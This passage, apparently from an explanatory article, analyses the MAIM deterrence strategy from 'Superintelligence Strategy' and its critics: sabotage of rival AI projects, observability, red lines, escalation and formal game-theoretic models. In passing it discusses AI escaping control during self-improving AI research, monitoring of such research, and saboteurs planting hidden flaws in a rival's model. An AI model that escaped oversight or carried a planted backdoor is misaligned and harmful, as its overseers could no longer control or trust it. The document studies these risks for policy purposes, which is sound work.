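The descriptive part is best read as a forecast. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he wasn't claiming China already thought in these terms. He expected governments to do so once more of their leaders believed that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also predicted that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

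A forecast of deterrence can help bring it about, since deterrence works only if governments believe in it. The moderator who featured Hendrycks's post on LessWrong praised its candour but complained that the paper presented things its authors wanted as inevitable, apparently in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. That description seems fair, though the approach isn't necessarily a fault in a strategy paper. But it means that later talk of MAIM among officials would be weak evidence that the prediction had been right all along.

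Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the standoff to be temporary. They hope it will gain time and give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that wants the benefits of more capable AI will have to reassure its rivals first. Hendrycks told Frazier that a project might eventually go ahead on terms other countries accept, for example with a clear promise to share the benefits.

### The strategies they reject

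The paper considers three other strategies, including a hands-off approach. Its supporters want no compulsory safety tests, no export controls on chips, and free release of the most advanced American models. They argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so wide access does little harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the approach is neither credible nor coherent as a security policy. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure such as power grids, and that a model with expert knowledge of viruses is dangerous in the wrong hands.

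A moratorium would halt AI development, either at once or when tests find a dangerous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that armies want those abilities. Each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret, and no one has a reliable way to check. They expect states to break any such treaty unless it is backed by verification or the threat of force.

This objection applies to voluntary restraint. MAIM is close to a moratorium on bids for superintelligence, enforced by rivals. Hendrycks moved even closer to a moratorium in November 2026, when he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the DealBook Summit. According to Constantin, Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more secure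 and reliable. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state.

Hendrycks presented the pause as a matter for American regulation, and said the midterm elections had given politicians room to discuss it. Regulation would force companies to stop, which addresses part of the 2025 objection but not the part about rival armies. An American pause would not by itself stop a Chinese project, so the plan would still need an agreement that both sides could verify, or a threat like the one in MAIM.

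The remaining option is a bid for monopoly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that anyone could keep such a project secret, because satellites would detect the site and people would notice that hundreds of leading researchers had vanished. Many researchers have family in rival countries, and others would fail to get a security clearance. China would have years to prepare sabotage.

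"Superintelligence Strategy" includes a diagram of the possible outcomes of a US project to build superintelligence. For the United States to end up with a monopoly, China must leave the project alone, the United States must stay ahead, the AI must remain under control as it improves itself, and the project must produce a weapon that overcomes nuclear deterrence. If each of these had a 70% chance, a generous figure chosen only for illustration, all four would happen about 24% of the time. Most of the other paths end in a severe international crisis, and the worst end in the death of everyone. The paper also mentions a gentler version, an international consortium like the physics laboratory CERN, but says it has attracted less interest from policymakers.

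### Keeping AI from terrorists

Deterrence works on governments that want to survive but may not work on a terrorist group, so the nonproliferation part of the strategy aims to deny such groups the means to do harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* divides this work into compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where the most advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests, so a group without many chips would struggle to build a leading one. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* lists the main measures:

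- ownership records for chips, and proof that old or broken ones have really gone out of use
- physical inspections of data centres, and cameras that run all day and show signs of tampering
- stronger enforcement of export controls, with larger penalties
- security features on the chips themselves, some of which need only a software update

Rival powers have reason to cooperate on tracking AI chips. The United States wants Russia to know where its own nuclear material is, and Hendrycks thinks each superpower should want the other to keep track of its own chips for the same reason. He made a similar point to Frazier about biological weapons, which superpowers have little use for but which could let a small group threaten them. The paper acknowledges that AI development may one day need fewer chips, in which case tracking them would protect much less.

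Information security means protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. The paper gives priority to stopping terrorists and disloyal insiders. This is much easier than stopping a superpower's spies, and it fits the idea that superpowers should remain open to one another's scrutiny.

AI security covers safeguards in the models and services themselves. The paper recommends that AI companies detect and block dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen requests and refuse known pathogens. It also recommends close monitoring wherever AI does AI research, because a loss of control could begin there. This part of the strategy is closest to Hendrycks's technical work of 2021 and 2022.

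### Competing without racing to superintelligence

Hendrycks expects the United States and China to keep competing. He told Frazier that they could compete in robots, drones and chips instead of racing to be first with superintelligence, much as the Cold War powers remained rivals after giving up on a nuclear monopoly.

Chips are the most urgent item. Hendrycks said that the West and its allies account for over 90% of the value added in making AI chips, but the supply chain ends in Taiwan. He said many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20% or more, and that an invasion would wipe out America's main advantage in AI. He wants more chips made in the United States and perhaps in allied countries. He thought the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, had done little for AI because much of the money went to Intel, which in his view makes no serious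 AI chips. He said China spends about as much every year as the whole act, roughly $50 billion.

The paper also recommends laws to govern AI agents. Hendrycks suggested holding them to the standard of a reasonable person, which courts already use to decide whether someone was careless. An agent that manages a person's affairs might also have a fiduciary duty to act in that person's interest. If a user told an agent to harass someone, the company running it could not simply disclaim responsibility. He accepted that liability would raise costs, and expected companies to pass some of the risk to insurers.

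Hendrycks also wants companies to tell the American government what their models can do. At a minimum, he said, they should report whatever they already report to the European Union. Otherwise China might know more about American AI than the president's advisers, which would be a serious handicap in a crisis over a rival's project. For political stability, the paper recommends using AI to improve government decisions and easing the effects of rapid automation on workers.

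The military advice is harder to reconcile with Hendrycks's 2023 warning about a "flash war" between automated defence systems. The 2025 paper calls AI-enabled weapons, and the careful use of AI in military command, increasingly essential to a country's strength. The word "careful" is consistent with that warning, but a state that automates its command systems because its rivals are doing so is responding to the same competitive pressure he blamed in 2023. MAIM would not restrain that state, because the threat of sabotage covers only bids for dominance.

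## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter: objections and replies

Eight days after "Superintelligence Strategy" came out in March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, published a critique titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted both that states could credibly threaten sabotage and that the threat would make a rival stop. More critics followed, and most thanked Hendrycks and his co-authors for raising the problem but criticized their answer. In September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at CAIS, published a single reply to several of these critics.

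Much of the early criticism compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim sees it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back, and that strike almost certainly gets through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and everyone understands all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of these conditions and may lack the other three.

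Hendrycks and Khoja rightly answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked, since a state that loses a training run has lost it whether or not it can name the saboteur. But MAIM still needs rivals to notice a dangerous project in time, have some shared idea of what would provoke sabotage, and be able to stop the project for long enough without starting a war.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

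Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case against the first of these conditions in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and CAIS funds. He describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing programme and wrongly conclude that China is trying to build superintelligence. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act until it is too late.

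Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but AI progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute makes a similar point using the first Soviet nuclear test. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test on paper filters, yet some officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. The first superintelligence is unlikely to produce comparable evidence.

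Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence are rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 suspicious projects were real bids, and spies flagged 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 other projects, so about two alarms in three would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. They reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, so it does not count against MAIM in particular. They add that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that most forecasts give rivals months or years between the automation of AI research and superintelligence.

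The point about lax security is good for now, although lax security helps China more than the United States. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, even if many Chinese firms publish their models. The claim that every race has this problem is less convincing. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close to superintelligence might speed up its own work, but under MAIM it has a plan for attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja think rational states would end up attacking anyway unless they find ways to cooperate. If they are wrong, MAIM makes false alarms more dangerous.

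Inspections would help, but in "Superintelligence Strategy" states obtain them by threatening sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting advanced AI development, points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states need something like inspections to know when to make that threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening ordinary data centres or other property until its rival allowed inspections, but the rival would treat this as blackmail.

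Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with espionage and move on to inspections later, which could work if the early spying is good enough. They also say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. However, the form that could arise without any agreement is also the one most exposed to Arnold's objection.

### Agreeing on a trigger

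Hendrycks's preferred red line is what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Training a model to be excellent at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not the company intends it. The company's own staff can't predict exactly what the model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training ends, while a foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the company.

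A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. It might automate a little more of its research each month, so that its rivals never see a clear moment to act.

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, doubts that there will be any such moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be tested and new weapons manufactured. On this view, neither side gets a sudden overall advantage. Wildeford and Delaney similarly noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal American models if it fell further back.

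Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI does the research. This answers the point about China's position in 2025, but only if progress speeds up sharply. If Mazarr is right about the pace, states have no obvious trigger for sabotage, but also much less reason to fear domination.

The reply to the objection that red lines are vague is stronger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney notes that nobody knows precisely what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that this uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

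These examples show that a threat can work without an exact threshold, but not that it can work when nobody is sure what has happened. Everyone notices a blackout or a jet crossing a border, but a company could automate its research for months before outsiders understood what was happening.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) is so vague that it would be useless as a threshold. They also allow that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, and that states could then use inspections to enforce earlier ones. This brings them closer to Abecassis, who wants to draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power. Such lines are far easier to monitor, but they would also delay many useful kinds of AI, and the result would be much like the moratorium that "Superintelligence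 Strategy" rejects.

### Stopping a project for long enough

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone spoils it. Even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, so somebody would probably notice an attack and switch off the power before it got far. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress. Abecassis admits this is a small sample.

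How much a delay matters depends on what success is worth. Let *V* be the value of success to a state, *L* the cost of a sabotaged attempt, and *s* the probability that sabotage works. If the state gets nothing from holding back, an attempt is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sL* on average. The threat deters only if this is negative, which requires:

s > V / (V + L)

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Value of success | Cost of a sabotaged attempt | Sabotage must work more than |
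|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50% of the time |
| 100 | 20 | 83% of the time |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% of the time |
| 100 | 100 | 50% of the time |

As the gains a state expects from superintelligence grow, sabotage has to be almost perfect to deter it. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as a route to dominating every rival, which is close to the largest prize a state could imagine. Persuading states of this makes them harder to deter.

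Sabotage is even less reliable against repeated attempts. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt and the state tries five times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The last row of the table shows one solution, which is to increase the loss from failure. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, where an attempt is likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, where the state ends up worse off even if the attempt succeeds. Spoiling a training run is deterrence by denial. To raise the loss from 20 to 100, a rival would probably have to attack things unrelated to the project, which is much more likely to lead to escalation.

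Rehman and his colleagues made a related point, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. In the first example, the state would therefore also lose 20 by holding back. Trying risks no extra loss, so any chance of success is worth taking. A promise that the rival will stop too could change this by reducing what the state loses if it holds back.

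By contrast, a government that fears losing control of its own AI project is much easier to deter. Suppose its leaders think that an attempt nobody sabotages has a 70% chance of a gain of 100 and a 30% chance of producing an AI that escapes, for a loss of 200. The attempt is then worth only 10 on average, and sabotage has to work just one time in three to deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research. It might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest ones. If it pressed on, others would know its intentions and could prepare. Hendrycks and Khoja still don't expect any state to press on against such a response.

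This is a retreat from the March paper, which compared the situation to MAD and said that "no power dares" to grab a strategic monopoly. Slowing a reckless project is useful, but less so than deterring one.

Their argument about physical vulnerability is stronger. Besides attacking data centres, states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, which would delay every project that needs them. Delaney adds that a saboteur might plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The victim might then hesitate to trust its own AI with anything military.

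These advantages may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over a race, warns that better monitoring and security could eventually make covert sabotage impractical. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a small conventional strike might be hard to distinguish from a nuclear one. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to hit the United States with long-range missiles that Americans would know were non-nuclear.

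Wildeford and Delaney point out that a victim can also deter the saboteur. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expect this, the threat of sabotage gives them little reason to stop their AI project.

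The opposite danger is that states attack too readily. Rehman and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with something close to paranoia. Arnold describes how a government that expects an attack once it looks close to superintelligence may decide to strike first, and how its rival can reason the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja dispute who the aggressor would be. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja say those words better describe a bid for total dominance. They expect other countries to accept this view eventually, much as they came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may happen, but escalation in a crisis depends on how the victim sees the attack, and a government that has just lost a data centre is unlikely to accept that it was the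 aggressor.

States have sometimes sabotaged nuclear programmes without starting a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's programme, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds cyber sabotage of North Korea's. It also mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb project, though that happened during an existing war. These cases are weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would react, because none of the targets was a nuclear superpower.

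The escalation ladder is Hendrycks and Khoja's main safeguard. They want states to begin with mild sabotage, which would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their point that sabotage can work anonymously. A developer who blames a spoiled training run on bad luck won't know it has been warned. To make the warning clear, the saboteur has to reveal something about what it did, which risks retaliation.

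Threats of mild sabotage are the most believable. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, and a few more against AI companies would probably not start a war. But developers can also recover most easily from these attacks. Sabotage severe enough to end a project would probably have to be physical, and a nuclear power might well answer it with force. The critics' case is strongest here, because states tend to face a tradeoff between doing lasting damage and avoiding war.

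Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They take this as a reason to keep data centres vulnerable. They make the same concession when they describe the world without their proposals. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors had expected MAIM to "become the default regime". By September, he and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption", which careful governments might turn into MAIM.

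Delaney's review puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- about 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless
- about 60% that China would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months
- about 60% that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are personal guesses, and Delaney acknowledges that the last affects the second, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The estimate also includes delays caused by actual attacks, so the chance that the threat alone would be enough, which is what deterrence usually means, should be lower.

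### What formal models add

Tyler Cowen asked in 2023 for a formal model of Hendrycks's evolutionary argument. Since 2025 several researchers have modelled the race between states, and they disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that two rivals are already racing, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a disaster would hurt both equally. To use made-up figures, suppose the prize is worth 100 and whoever deploys first creates a 20% chance of a disaster, with a loss of 1,000 for each side, or 200 on average.

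| Outcome | Average result for one state |
|---|---|
| It deploys first | 100 − 200 = −100 |
| Its rival deploys first | 0 − 200 = −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 |

Both states would be better off if neither deployed. But a state that is sure its rival will deploy does better by going first, because it faces the disaster either way and at least gets the prize. The 200 appears in both results and cancels out, so a larger disaster wouldn't deter either state. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

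Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can hold if the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. The table meets this condition, with 200 for the risk and 100 for the advantage. Restraint then depends on whether each state believes the other might stop.

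Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the winner's gains. Reliable sabotage could also help, because a state that can stop its rival no longer has to assume that the rival will deploy, and so it can wait. If sabotage is unreliable, though, the state is back in Tan's race, with the added danger that someone will attack.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about restraint. It models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how high the costs must be before pausing serves their own interests. The size of the lead also matters. A state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

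*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could persuade its rival that it won't abuse its power, a problem that sabotage leaves open. In the paper's model, the leader knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't and may attack out of fear. The leader can try to reassure it by making sacrifices, for example by limiting its own freedom to act. Delaney doubts that promises of restraint would reassure a rival much, because a state that had gained a decisive advantage would no longer face the pressures that normally make states keep their word. A sincere promise not to dominate anyone also wouldn't address the fear that the AI itself might escape.

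### Governments and rival strategies

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have adopted MAIM or formally rejected it. In early 2026, Mazarr found little sign that either thought in these terms. In his account, American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that security analysts in both countries already understood the stakes. That may be true, but deterrence has to influence the people who make the decisions.

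Official policy could also move in the opposite direction. *AI Security Priorities*, a research and policy agenda published in July 2026, recommends that the United States fill "a significant gap" by adopting a national AI deterrence strategy. The strategy would threaten economic sanctions and other penalties to protect American AI from theft and sabotage. A government that followed this advice would be trying to deter the kind of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

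Researchers at RAND have proposed similar protection as a route to stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Mazarr would add formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

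Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic. Much depends on how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself. If progress is gradual, a country that falls behind has time to catch up, and Mazarr's approach carries less risk of war. If a short lead can turn into dominance within months, well-protected data centres would leave the country that is behind with few options between submitting and launching a major attack.
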